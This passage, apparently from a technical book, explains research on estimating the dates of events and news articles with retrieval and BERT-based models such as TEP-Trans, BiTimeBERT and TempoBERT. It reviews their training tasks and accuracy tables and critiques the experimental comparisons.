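Wikipedia leaves out many minor events and gives only the year of others. For example, it had nothing on the premiere of Toru Takemitsu's *Archipelago* in Aldeburgh, England, on 18 June 1993. In *Event Occurrence Date Estimation based on Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2021) instead searched the *New York Times* archive of 1987–2007. Their method, TEP-Trans, can estimate dates by day, week, month or year. To train and test it, they assembled EventTime, a set of 22,398 events from the same period, each with its exact day. They took the events from Wikipedia's pages about single years and from the On This Day website, and removed duplicates by hand.

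First, a program extracts up to 15 keywords from the event description, and a search engine returns the 50 articles that match them best. The search engine ranks articles by BM25, a standard score that is higher when an article contains the keywords often and that gives rare words more weight than common ones.

The method then turns the articles into four time series, each with one number for every month of the archive. One series counts the retrieved articles published in each month. Another counts the dates that the articles mention. A mention of "May 1990" adds 1 to that month. The method divides a mention of a longer period evenly among its months, so "from January to May 2000" adds 1/5 to each of those five months. It treats an open-ended expression such as "after March 2000" as a period that runs to the end of the archive.

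The remaining two series are weighted versions of these counts. An article counts in proportion to its BM25 score, divided by the highest score among the 50. A date mention counts in proportion to the similarity between its sentence and the event description, which a BERT-type model measures by comparing their vectors. For month *i*, the weighted count of date mentions is

*X*(*i*) = Σ sim(*e*, *s*) / |*t*|

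where the sum runs over every time expression *t* that covers month *i*, |*t*| is the number of months it covers, *s* is the sentence it occurs in, and *e* is the event description.

One of the researchers' examples is the bombing of a ferry in the Philippines in February 2004. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the search finds only three articles. One is from February 2004 and one from March, and both mention February 2004. The third is from October and mentions a period from February to May. If their relevance scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the similarities of their sentences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the four series are:

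| Month | Articles | Weighted articles | Date mentions | Weighted date mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| March 2004 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| April 2004 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| May 2004 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| October 2004 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All other months are zero. The plain article count leaves three months tied, but the date mentions clearly favour February.

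Finally, the method rescales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and passes all four to a neural network. The first layers combine each month with its neighbours. A *transformer*, the kind of network that BERT and GPT models use, then relates months to one another across the whole twenty years. The network outputs one score per month, and the same formula as in the BERT classifier turns the scores into probabilities. Because the network receives no words from the description or the articles, it has to learn what coverage of an event usually looks like over time and can't learn that a certain name belongs to 1995.

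For comparison, Wang and colleagues also rewrote the descriptions as questions, such as "When did Sarah Balabagan return to the Philippines?", and put them to DrQA, a widely used question-answering system. Accuracy on the EventTime test events was:

| Method | Day | Week | Month | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| LSTM of Honovich and colleagues | – | – | – | 15.6% |
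| DrQA on the *Times* archive, relative dates converted | 4.0% | – | 7.4% | 19.3% |
| DrQA on Wikipedia | 7.9% | – | 11.6% | 26.7% |
| Most common publication date in the top 15 articles | 1.4% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| Date in the most similar sentence | 9.5% | 17.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| TEP-Trans | 16.4% | 23.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |

On the newspaper archive, DrQA often gave answers like "yesterday" or "last month". Its accuracy by year was only 11.5% before the researchers converted these answers to calendar dates. The most common publication date falls in the correct week for 15.5% of events but on the correct day for only 1.4%, probably because a morning newspaper reports an event the day after it happens. The dates mentioned in the text compensate for this delay. By month, accuracy is 25.9% with the two series based on publication dates, 23.7% with the two based on date mentions, and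 30.9% with all four.

The average error of TEP-Trans is 1,236 days, 167 weeks, 36 months or 3.0 years, depending on the unit. These are all roughly three years, although accuracy more than doubles when the unit changes from days to years. When dating by month, the method is exactly right for 31% of events, so its average error on the rest is more than four years. This is what one would expect if the search either finds the event, and with it a precise date, or finds a different event from another time.

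Longer descriptions give the search more information. Month-level accuracy was 35.9% for descriptions of more than 17 words and 25.7% for shorter ones. The number of peaks in the coverage made a larger difference, with accuracy of 36.2% for events with few peaks and 20.4% for events with many.

### Where each kind of evidence fails

Some of the gap between TEP-Trans and the LSTM of Honovich and colleagues comes from the choice of score, since the LSTM seldom finds the exact year on WOTD either. But the LSTM's average error on EventTime was still 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 for always guessing the year with the most events. Words like "sword" and "spacecraft" help to tell one century from another, but few words distinguish 1989 from 2003. A news archive can be used to date an event to the day, but only within the years it covers. TEP-Trans discards any dates before that period that an article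 mentions, so it could not place Henry IV in 1399.

The wording of a description can mislead models when an event involves people or things more typical of another period. Portugal expelled the Jesuits in 1911, but the two main models from Honovich and colleagues dated the expulsion to 1559 and 1581, probably because most Jesuits in the training data are from the sixteenth century. The word-averaging model also confused the two Queen Elizabeths, dating the knighting of Francis Drake (1581) to 2013 and the appointment of Ted Hughes as Poet Laureate (1984) to 1579.

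Looking up an event doesn't always help a model date it. The Wikipedia sentences about Drake's knighting included the correct date. In 1984 the United States made William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, an honorary citizen. The sentences about that event also included the correct date, but they mentioned years from Penn's lifetime too, and the word-averaging model answered 1721.

Searching a newspaper's archive works poorly for events that the newspaper never reported. EventTime includes the accidental death of a North Carolina teenager at a Halloween party in October 1990, which the *Los Angeles Times* covered but *The New York Times* did not. TEP-Trans predicted October 1996, presumably because the search found other articles about Halloween. Recurring events are also difficult to date. For a flu outbreak that strained Britain's health service in January 2000, TEP-Trans predicted November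 2005. The search can also return mostly articles about a more famous event. Turin was chosen in June 1999 to host the 2006 Winter Olympics, but most of the articles found were about the Games, and TEP-Trans predicted February 2006.

A related article about a different event can still help with dating if it comes from the right time. *NewsRECON* (2026) presents a system that dates news photographs by searching for relevant articles. In a manual check of 30 photographs for which the search had found a single relevant article, 27 of the articles had the right date and place, but only 11 described the same event as the photograph.

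Newspapers return to old events on anniversaries and when something similar happens, which could also cause dating errors. *Memory Remains* (2016) documents the second effect among Wikipedia readers. After the Germanwings crash of March 2015, views of the article on American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in 2001, rose the same day and stayed high for several days. If newspaper coverage follows the same pattern, the article count will have a false peak years after the event. Dates mentioned in the articles can correct for this, since articles that look back often give the original date. Wang and colleagues show two that do, published six and nine years after an event. But they did not test anniversaries separately, so it is unclear how often the correction works.

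Later projects have used far more events and models that need no search. In *HistoryBankQA*, Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta (2025) extracted over 10 million dated events from Wikipedia in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the recorded date for 48.8% of their English questions. *Time-R1* describes a fairly small model that learned to infer dates from the headlines and abstracts of over 200,000 *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2023. BiTimeBERT was an earlier attempt to store an archive's knowledge in the model itself. It found the right year for 31.9% of EventTime events from the description alone and for 42.0% with one retrieved article, slightly more than TEP-Trans did with fifty articles.

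## Training BiTimeBERT on a dated news archive

BiTimeBERT is a BERT model with extra training on *The New York Times* of 1987–2007. It needs the newspaper only during training, whereas TEP-Trans has to search for fifty newspaper articles for every event it dates. Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2022), in *TimeBERT*, presented the model under that name. They added the "Bi" in 2023, presumably to refer to the two kinds of time used in training, timestamps and content time.

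### Hiding dates and predicting the month

BERT's original training had two tasks, filling in hidden tokens and deciding whether two passages were consecutive in the source text. Wang and colleagues changed the first task and replaced the second. They started from the finished BERT model, since training one from scratch would have taken much more computation, and continued its pretraining on all the articles except 50,000 that they kept for testing. The model went through the articles ten times, which took about 80 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

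In the new version of the first task, a program finds the time expressions in an article and picks 30% of them at random. It then picks other words at random, skipping the remaining time expressions, until it has picked 15% of all tokens. As in BERT, a blank replaces 80% of the picked tokens, a random token replaces 10%, the other 10% stay as they are, and the model predicts the original token in every picked position.

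Suppose an article has 400 tokens, including ten time expressions of two tokens each. The program picks three whole expressions (6 tokens) and then 54 of the other 380 tokens, for a total of 60. It therefore picks 30% of the date tokens but only about 14% of the others. In the researchers' example, an article of 5 January 1990 about a conductors' conference, the program hides "today through Sunday" and leaves "1990" visible. The model can use the visible dates to fill in the hidden ones, so it can learn how the dates in an article relate to each other.

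In the second task, the model predicts the month in which the newspaper published the article. It does so from the vector of the start marker, using the classifier from the first section with 246 months to choose from. (Training on years or days instead gave worse results on most tests.)

The two tasks affect each other because an article from 1990 may well contain "1990", and a model that sees this can copy the year. Hiding some dates forces the model to use other clues as well, but hiding all of them removes much of the best evidence. Wang and colleagues tried hiding from 0% to 100% of the dates and found that hiding up to about half tended to work better than hiding more. Accuracy was highest at 30% for the *New York Times* articles and the EventTime events, 20% for WOTD, and 10% for articles from the London *Times*.

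Training reduces the penalties for both tasks together. Wang and colleagues print no formula for this joint loss, but they state that every task uses *cross-entropy*, which is the penalty −log P(correct answer) from the first section. With equal weights, the joint loss for one article is

*L* = −(1/|*M*|) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *a*) − log P(*m* | *h*)

where *M* is the set of picked positions, the sum runs over every position *i* in it, *w*ᵢ is the original token there, *a* is the altered article, *m* is the true month, and *h* is the vector of the start marker. In the second term, spreading the probability evenly over the 246 months costs log 246, or about 5.5. Giving the true month a probability of 50% costs about 0.7.

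The researchers also tried a third task, swapping dates. Half of the time, a program replaces time expressions with others of the same granularity, such as "1990" with "2000", and the model has to tell from the neighbouring words whether a date was swapped. They trained a BERT model on this task and on ordinary token hiding, and called it BERT-TIR. It beat BERT on most tests, but they left swapping out of the final model because it uses the same dates as the hiding task and lowered some scores. The comparison put swapping at a slight disadvantage, though, because BERT-TIR was not trained to predict months.

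### Dating newspaper articles

NYT-Timestamp consists of the 50,000 *New York Times* articles that Wang and colleagues had kept back. TDA-Timestamp consists of 50,000 articles from the Times Digital Archive, published between 1785 and 2009. The researchers fine-tuned every model on 80% of each set, tuned it on 10%, and tested it on the remaining 10%. They included a control, BERT-NYT, which went through the same newspaper articles as BiTimeBERT but with BERT's two original tasks. The table gives accuracy, with the mean absolute error (MAE) in brackets:

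| Model | *New York Times*, year | *New York Times*, month | London *Times*, year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.8% (7.1 years) | 0.4% (81.8 months) | 0.5% (75.4 years) |
| BERT | 35.0% (1.6) | 2.6% (22.7) | 15.8% (44.9) |
| BERT-NYT | 38.7% (1.4) | 8.2% (18.4) | 15.0% (45.2) |
| BERT-TIR | 48.1% (1.1) | 20.3% (13.5) | 17.7% (43.5) |
| BiTimeBERT | 58.7% (0.8) | 31.1% (9.5) | 19.0% (40.1) |

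A model that identified an article's year but picked the month at random would get the month right one time in twelve. BERT identified the year 35.0% of the time, so picking months at random would give it a month accuracy of 35.0% / 12 = 2.9%, close to its actual 2.6%. BERT could therefore often identify the year, but did no better than chance at finding the month within it. The same calculation for BiTimeBERT gives 4.9%, compared with an actual accuracy of 31.1%.

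Ordinary further training on the same news raised year-level accuracy only from 35.0% to 38.7%, while BiTimeBERT's tasks raised it to 58.7%. One reason is that an article's timestamp is not part of its text. From an article that names a senator and says "yesterday", BERT-NYT could learn which names and topics go with that senator, but often not when the events happened. Training the model to predict the month supplies this missing information. A model of this size apparently learns little about dates from a newspaper's text unless its training also connects the text to its date.

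This also makes the comparison uneven. BERT and BERT-NYT learned document dating only from the 40,000 articles in the fine-tuning set, while BiTimeBERT had already been trained on the same task with more than 1.7 million dated articles from the same newspaper. A BERT model fine-tuned directly on all of those articles would have been a stronger baseline. And since the test articles are a random sample, many have closely related articles in the pretraining data. In their follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have given BiTimeBERT an unintended advantage.

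The London *Times* is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because it is a different newspaper and most of its articles are older. BiTimeBERT gained only 3 points over BERT on it. It found the exact year for one article in five, but its average error was 40 years, so the articles it got wrong must have been off by about 50 years on average. That is hardly better than always guessing the middle of the range, which would be off by about 56 years if the articles were spread evenly. Some articles probably contain a legible date or a telltale name, while the garbled text of many others probably gives the model few clues. The model also had only about 180 fine-tuning articles for each year.

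### Dating events

The tests on EventTime and WOTD show whether what the model learned from long articles is useful for one-line descriptions by other writers. The researchers also tested the models with extra text. For EventTime this was the best-matching newspaper article with its timestamp, and for WOTD it was the Wikipedia sentences that Honovich and colleagues had collected. The accuracies were:

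| Model | EventTime, year | EventTime, month | EventTime with article, year | EventTime with article, month | WOTD, year | WOTD with Wikipedia, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.7% | 5.1% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| BERT-NYT | 21.3% | 5.2% | 34.5% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| BERT-TIR | 25.4% | 6.8% | 36.5% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| BiTimeBERT | 31.9% | 13.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% | 11.6% | 23.1% |

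When the models were given only the EventTime descriptions, ordinary training on the news made no difference, although the newspaper had covered many of the events. BiTimeBERT's accuracy by year was about 50% higher than BERT's. Its average error fell by a smaller proportion, from 3.5 to 3.1 years, so it evidently recognised more events but was still far off on the others.

Using one article, BiTimeBERT identified the correct month less often than TEP-Trans did using fifty articles (25.8% against 30.9%), but its average error was smaller (29 months against 36). TEP-Trans's elaborate search therefore still had some value, at least for finding the exact month.

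BiTimeBERT's results on WOTD were weaker. Using the descriptions alone, its accuracy was 11.6%, barely above the 11.4% that Wang and colleagues cite as the earlier best, and plain BERT scored well below that. A classifier that chooses among hundreds of years needs many examples, and WOTD has only about 5,400 events for fine-tuning. BiTimeBERT's average error was 48.5 years, compared with 51.6 for Honovich and colleagues' LSTM. Adding the Wikipedia sentences reduced BiTimeBERT's error to 33.7 years, slightly less than that of the best of the three people who had dated a sample of the events from memory.

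The WOTD test with Wikipedia sentences is also the only case where ordinary training on the news helped a lot. It doubled BERT's accuracy, from 9.7% to 20.0%, and BiTimeBERT's special tasks added only another 3 points. Perhaps training on news articles, which are full of dates, made BERT better at picking out the relevant year from several sentences.

Wang and colleagues also used the model in QANA, a system that answers questions like the earlier one about the stolen Munch painting. QANA normally estimates when an event happened from the publication dates of the articles it finds. With BiTimeBERT's estimates instead, it answered 22.4% of 500 test questions exactly right from a single article, up from 21.0%, a gain of seven questions. With fifteen articles, the gain was only one question.

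### What each task contributes

To separate the effects of the tasks, Wang and colleagues trained five versions of the model, each for three rounds instead of ten. In this table of accuracies, the document-dating scores are from the 2023 paper and the event-dating scores from the 2022 version:

| Training tasks | *New York Times*, year | *New York Times*, month | London *Times*, year | EventTime, year | WOTD, year |
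|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiding of tokens | 37.0% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 21.5% | 8.7% |
| Hiding dates first | 39.9% | 8.8% | 15.0% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicting the month | 49.9% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 27.0% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary hiding and predicting the month | 51.5% | 23.9% | 15.3% | 26.1% | 11.2% |
| Hiding dates first and predicting the month | 56.1% | 27.4% | 18.5% | 29.5% | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement on *New York Times* articles comes from predicting the month. Adding this task to hiding words at random raises year-level accuracy by 14.5 points, and choosing dates first when hiding words adds another 4.6. One would expect this if the main benefit were early practice at the test task. But predicting the month also adds 4.6 points on EventTime, whose descriptions are very different from newspaper articles, so the model must have learned something about events too.

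On the London *Times*, adding month prediction to ordinary word masking raises the score by only about 1 point, while adding both month prediction and the task of filling in hidden dates raises it by about 4. The researchers don't explain why. Possibly, predicting months only from 1987–2007 teaches the model clues specific to those years, while filling in dates teaches it how texts use dates in general.

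The average errors on WOTD fit this idea. Training only to predict the month gave an error of 65.7 years, compared with 55.7 for ordinary masking, although it slightly raised accuracy. Training on both special tasks lowered the error to 51.1 years. The follow-up paper repeated the experiment on a reduced set of articles, and month prediction alone again increased the error, from 57.7 to 62.1 years.

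The researchers also ran the test from the first section, which picks the year whose vector is closest to the event's and needs no fine-tuning. BERT was right for 3.0% of the EventTime events and BERT-NYT for 4.8%, no better than chance. BERT-TIR reached 11.3% and BiTimeBERT 14.3%. BiTimeBERT has an advantage on this test because its training adjusts the vector of the start marker to predict dates. A description of an event from 1994 and the text "1994" alone are both associated with the same few months, so their vectors are likely to end up close together. BERT-NYT might contain some of the same knowledge in a form that comparing vectors doesn't reveal.

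### TempoBERT and the dating of single sentences

TempoBERT, a slightly older model, connects text to its date in a simpler way. In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021) put a special token for the year at the start of each training sentence, such as a token for 2021 before "Joe Biden is the President of the United States". Training sometimes hides this token, and the model has to predict it from the sentence like any other missing word. To date a new sentence, a user puts a blank in front of it and the model fills in the year, without a separate classifier. A user can also give the year and leave a blank elsewhere, and the model predicts a word to suit that year.

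Rosin and colleagues tested the model on *New York Times* sentences from 1981 to 2020, with 10,000 for each year. They split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The sentences average 22 tokens, so many of them contain no clue to their date. The accuracies were:

| Model | Decade (4 classes) | Year (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline without fine-tuned BERT | 48.6% | 7.4% |
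| BERT, fine-tuned on half the sentences | 53.0% | 8.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on all the sentences | 53.1% | 9.7% |
| TempoBERT | 52.7% | 9.2% |

TempoBERT came close to an ordinary fine-tuned BERT but did not beat it. Its main purpose was to detect changes in the meaning of words, such as "awful", which once meant something like marvellous. Its dating accuracy depended on how often training hid the year token. In a test by decade, accuracy was 32.4% if training never hid the year token and 49.5% if it hid it as often as any other token. Accuracy was higher still when the researchers set a separate rate of 10% or more for the year token, and they used 90% for the final model.

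When Wang and colleagues ran the test by year with their own models, BERT scored 10.0%, BERT-NYT 10.2% and BiTimeBERT 12.5%. They took TempoBERT's 9.2% from the original paper, so the conditions differed. For example, they fine-tuned for ten rounds, while Rosin and colleagues had fine-tuned their BERT for three. More importantly, TempoBERT had learned about dates from 320,000 sentences, while BiTimeBERT had the whole newspaper archive as well, so the result doesn't show which training method is better. Many of the test sentences from 1987–2007 presumably come from articles in BiTimeBERT's pretraining data, so the model may already have been trained on them together with their month.

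### Years outside the archive

Wang and colleagues argue that BiTimeBERT generalises well to periods outside its pretraining data. One piece of evidence is its performance on the sentences from 1981–1986 and 2008–2020, for which such overlap is impossible:

| Model | 1987–2007 | 1981–1986 and 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| BERT-NYT | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| BiTimeBERT | 13.4% | 11.5% |

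BiTimeBERT beats BERT by 3.7 points for years inside the period and by 1.1 points for years outside it. The smaller lead is still encouraging, because ordinary training on the same news slightly lowered BERT's score for those outside years.

The researchers' other main example is WOTD, whose events go back to 1302. BiTimeBERT beat BERT by 4.4 points on the descriptions alone, or about 30 of some 680 test events. According to the follow-up paper, 58 of the test events are from 1987–2007, the years the archive covers, so much of the lead could in principle come from those years. However, the follow-up also breaks down results by period for the successor model, BiTimeBERT 2.0. With the Wikipedia sentences, this model did at least as well as a BERT with ordinary news training in every 50-year interval, and some of its largest leads were between 1700 and 1850.

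In both tests, fine-tuning included labelled examples from years outside 1987–2007. The results are therefore evidence that training a model to date texts from 1987–2007 makes it easier for the model to learn to date texts from other years, given examples. They can't show whether BiTimeBERT could date an event from 1975 without labelled examples from the 1970s.

For that, Wang and colleagues tried ten short queries about recurring events, such as "Summer Olympic Games" and "French presidential election", without fine-tuning. They ranked the years from 1966 to 1986 by how similar their vectors were to the vector of the query. To score a ranking, they used *average precision*. At each correct year in the ranking, one calculates the share of correct years among all the years up to that point, and then averages these shares. If an event took place in two years, and they are ranked first and fourth,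 the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mean over the ten queries was:

| Model | 1966–1986 | 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| BERT-NYT | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| BERT-TIR | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| BiTimeBERT | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Random rankings would score about 0.38 in both periods because some of these events happen so often. BERT and BERT-NYT therefore score close to chance, and BiTimeBERT scores clearly above it, even for the years before the archive begins.

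But ten queries are few, and they overlap. Between 1966 and 1986, the FIFA World Cup, the Asian Games, the Commonwealth Games and the US midterm elections all took place in the same six years. The Summer Olympics and the US presidential elections shared another five, and all eleven of these years are even. A model with a general preference for even years would do well without knowing anything about the individual events. The archive also isn't silent about this period, since an article from 1988 may well mention the Olympics of 1984. (A similar test with ten queries about the September 11 attacks has a comparable weakness, because the right answer is always 2001.)

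BiTimeBERT does badly on a more direct test in the follow-up paper. Wang and colleagues took the 213 WOTD test events from 1919 to 2018 and chose the closest of those 100 years for each, again without fine-tuning. BiTimeBERT found the right year for 10 of the 58 events from 1987–2007, and BERT for none. For the 128 earlier events, BiTimeBERT was right 3 times and BERT 4 times, with average errors of 27.6 and 23.1 years. For the 27 events after 2007, BERT was right once and BiTimeBERT never. These numbers are too small to show that the extra training did harm, but they provide no evidence that the model's knowledge of dates extends beyond the archive unless fine-tuning provides examples.

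If BiTimeBERT correctly dated documents or events from outside the archive's years, the result would still be hard to interpret, because it started from BERT, which had already trained on books and a version of Wikipedia from about 2018. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a similar problem with adding small modules for separate periods to a pretrained model, which may retain knowledge from other periods. It therefore trains its models from scratch on separate slices of time.

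### BiTimeBERT 2.0

In the follow-up, revised in 2025, Wang and colleagues removed all sentences without a time expression from the training text, which left about 1.4 million articles and cut the training time from 80 to 38 hours. They also changed the training tasks, hiding not only dates but also 30% of the words that indicate the order of events, such as "before", "after" and "during".

The researchers also trained the model to detect replaced names of people. A program replaces half of the names still visible with names from other articles of the same month. In an article from May 2007 about the rapper Busta Rhymes, it replaced Tupac Shakur, another rapper, with Antonin Scalia, a judge. The researchers wanted the model to learn which people belong to which period, but because both names come from the same month, the date doesn't help to detect the swap. The model has to learn what each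 person is known for, and any connection with time is indirect.

To distinguish the effect of the new tasks from that of the smaller collection, the researchers also trained the original BiTimeBERT on the filtered text:

| Test | BiTimeBERT | BiTimeBERT, filtered text | BiTimeBERT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, year | 58.7% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| *New York Times*, month | 31.1% | 23.5% | 29.1% |
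| London *Times*, year | 19.0% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| EventTime, year | 31.9% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| EventTime, month | 13.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| EventTime with article, year | 42.0% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| EventTime with article, month | 25.8% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| WOTD, year | 11.6% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| WOTD with Wikipedia, year | 23.1% | 21.7% | 24.8% |

Filtering the text lowered every score, and the new tasks made up for some or all of the loss. The original model still scored clearly higher on the *New York Times* articles. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it trained on the full archive, which has more articles closely related to the test articles. If so, part of its 58.7% score comes from those related articles, although a larger collection could help in other ways too.

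BiTimeBERT 2.0 is slightly better than the original on the London *Times* and WOTD, the two datasets whose dates extend furthest beyond the archive's. It correctly dates about 46 more of 5,000 London articles and about 6 more of 680 WOTD events when the Wikipedia sentences are left out. The researchers ran every experiment five times, but their significance tests compared the new model with one trained on filtered text using the original tasks, not with the original model. On the London *Times*, the new model's average error is larger than the original's, at 42.1 years against 40.1.

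Removing tasks one at a time lowered accuracy. After three rounds of training on the filtered text, accuracy in dating *New York Times* articles to the year was 50.0% with month prediction, the extended hiding task and names, 48.1% without names, 45.3% with month prediction alone, and 32.6% with ordinary hiding.

In the test without fine-tuning on WOTD events, the new model correctly dated 6 of the 128 events before 1987 and 5 of the 27 events after 2007, compared with 3 and 0 for the original. Its average error on the later events was 8.4 years. The archive ends in June 2007, so any information the model had about the later events must have come from BERT's initial training. The shorter training on news may have preserved more of that information. A model trained with the original tasks on filtered text also did better than the original model, correctly dating 5 of the earlier events and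 2 of the later ones.

More recent work on document dating uses other data, so there is no direct comparison with BiTimeBERT. *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on three other collections. *Chronologic* (2026) describes a date predictor that focuses on 1831–1930 and gives a probability distribution over dates instead of choosing a single class. Its scoring method gives higher scores to predictions closer to the true date, while BiTimeBERT's training penalty did not take closeness into account.

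## How years, months and days change the result

Wang and colleagues pretrained BiTimeBERT to predict each article's month, though years or days would also have been possible. For the tests, they then fine-tuned the model separately for years, months and days, with a new classifier for each unit.

### Training on one unit and testing on another

To compare the units for pretraining, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the model, which predicted years, months and days respectively. Each version went through the newspaper archive three times and also learned to fill in hidden dates. The researchers then fine-tuned all three for every dataset and every unit, which made eleven tests. The accuracies were:

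| Test | Trained on years | Trained on months | Trained on days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, year | 57.5% | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| *New York Times*, month | 19.5% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| *New York Times*, day | 0.34% | 0.72% | 0.64% |
| EventTime, year | 30.7% | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| EventTime, month | 8.6% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| EventTime, day | 0.76% | 1.83% | 1.27% |
| WOTD, year | 9.8% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
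| WOTD with Wikipedia, year | 20.6% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| London *Times*, year | 17.9% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| London *Times*, month | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| London *Times*, day | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Training on months gave the highest accuracy in nine of the eleven tests. Training on years did slightly better at finding the year of a *New York Times* article or an EventTime event, by margins of about 70 of 5,000 articles and 27 of 2,240 events. By mean absolute error (MAE), training on months was best in only six tests.

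In the follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues write that month training significantly improved results over year training in tests by year as well as by month. For tests by year, their claim holds for WOTD and the London *Times*, but not for the *New York Times* articles or EventTime.

The researchers attribute the weak results of day training to the number of classes. The archive covers 7,475 days but only 246 months, so there are only about 240 articles for each day, compared with roughly 7,000 for each month. A model that predicts days therefore needs more articles, and probably more rounds of training, than this one had. The researchers expected years to be easy to predict in pretraining but to prepare the model less well for harder tests.

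Months may also work well because of how the training penalty treats errors. If the classes are years, articles from January and December 1995 have the same right answer, so the model isn't trained to tell them apart. If the classes are days, two reports on the same trial, printed on a Tuesday and a Wednesday, have different right answers, and the penalty is the same for a miss of one day as for a miss of ten years. Many news stories last for days or weeks, so a month is probably closer to the period over which articles resemble each other.

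The choice of unit matters less than whether the model is trained to predict dates. Without date prediction, the model scored only 39.9% by year and 8.8% by month on *New York Times* articles after three rounds of training, far below the weakest of the three versions trained with it.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because Wang and colleagues give two sets of figures for what appears to be the same model. Their experiment on the contribution of each task, in the previous section, also includes a version trained for three rounds on hidden dates and months. Most of its scores match those of the month version here to the second decimal, but the scores differ on two tests. On the London *Times* by month, the accuracy is either 1.94% or 1.30%, and the average error is either 595 or 643 months. On WOTD with Wikipedia sentences, the accuracy is the same, but the average error is either 36.8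 or 32.9 years. The researchers don't explain the difference.

That discrepancy on the London *Times* is more than twice the largest gap between the three versions on the same test. On WOTD, year training has an average error of 35.7 years. Month training's error is smaller if the correct figure is 32.9 years, but larger if it is 36.8. Discrepancies like these could cast doubt on year training's 1.2-point lead on EventTime, but month training's eight-point lead on *New York Times* articles by month is far too large for that.

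### The same error in years and in months

On *New York Times* articles, the full BiTimeBERT, trained for ten rounds, had an average error of 0.80 in the test by year and 9.54 in the test by month. This looks like a large deterioration until one remembers that the second number is in months, and 9.54 months is also 0.80 years. Wang and colleagues don't make this conversion. For all their tests of the full model at both units, it gives:

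| Test | Accuracy, year | Accuracy, month | MAE, year test | MAE, month test | MAE, month test, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 58.7% | 31.1% | 0.80 years | 9.5 months | 0.80 |
| EventTime | 31.9% | 13.0% | 3.12 years | 34.8 months | 2.90 |
| EventTime with article | 42.0% | 25.8% | 2.40 years | 28.9 months | 2.41 |
| London *Times* | 19.0% | 2.4% | 40.1 years | 580.3 months | 48.4 |

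In the first three rows, accuracy drops sharply while the average error hardly changes or even improves. This can happen because rounding to years can either hide an error or enlarge it. If a system dates a January 1995 article to December 1995, it is off by eleven months, but a test by year counts the answer as perfect. If it dates a December 1995 article to January 1996, the one-month error counts as a full year.

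On average these two effects cancel out. Take an error of three months towards the future. For an article from January to September, the predicted date is still in the same year, so the error is zero. For an article from October to December, it is in the next year, so the error is one year. If articles are equally common in all months, the average is 3/12 of a year, which is exactly three months. The same is true for any error of *d* months:

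(1/12) Σ ⌊(*j* + *d*)/12⌋ = *d*/12

Here *j* is the true month, numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, and the sum runs over all twelve. The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Errors towards the past work the same way. So rounding a set of predicted months to years should leave the average error roughly unchanged, as long as the size of the errors doesn't depend on the month.

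Rounding to years can raise accuracy but not lower it. An answer that is one month off then counts as correct in eleven cases out of twelve, and one that is six months off in half of cases. Accuracy by year therefore includes many near misses as well as exact answers, and it can't be calculated from accuracy by month without knowing how large the errors were.

Arithmetic alone does not explain why both scores are 0.80, though, because they come from separately fine-tuned classifiers. The one that chose among 21 years could have been better at finding years. Evidently, asking for the month of a *New York Times* article gives a more precise answer without increasing the average error.

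### Comparing accuracy with chance

On *New York Times* articles, BiTimeBERT's accuracy is about 12 times that of random guessing (4.77%) by year and about 76 times (0.41%) by month, so by this measure the month result is the stronger one. With *n* equally likely dates, this gain over chance is

gain = accuracy × *n*

If a system can identify the year but picks the month at random, its accuracy falls to a twelfth when the unit changes from years to months. The number of classes grows about twelvefold, so the gain stays the same. If the gain rises at a finer unit, the system must have some information about that unit. If the gain falls, the system has lost some ability it had at the coarser unit.

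The size of the gain is harder to interpret. A perfect system has a gain of 21 by year, 246 by month and 7,475 by day, so a poor result by day can easily have a larger gain than a perfect result by year. It is safer to look at how the gain changes on the same dataset. For the version of BiTimeBERT that trained on months for three rounds, the gains are:

| Test | Year | Month | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
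| *New York Times* | 12 | 67 | 54 |
| EventTime | 6 | 27 | 137 |
| London *Times* | 41 | 34 or 51 | 6 |

(The London *Times* has two values by month because of the two conflicting accuracies.)

### Where finer units stop helping

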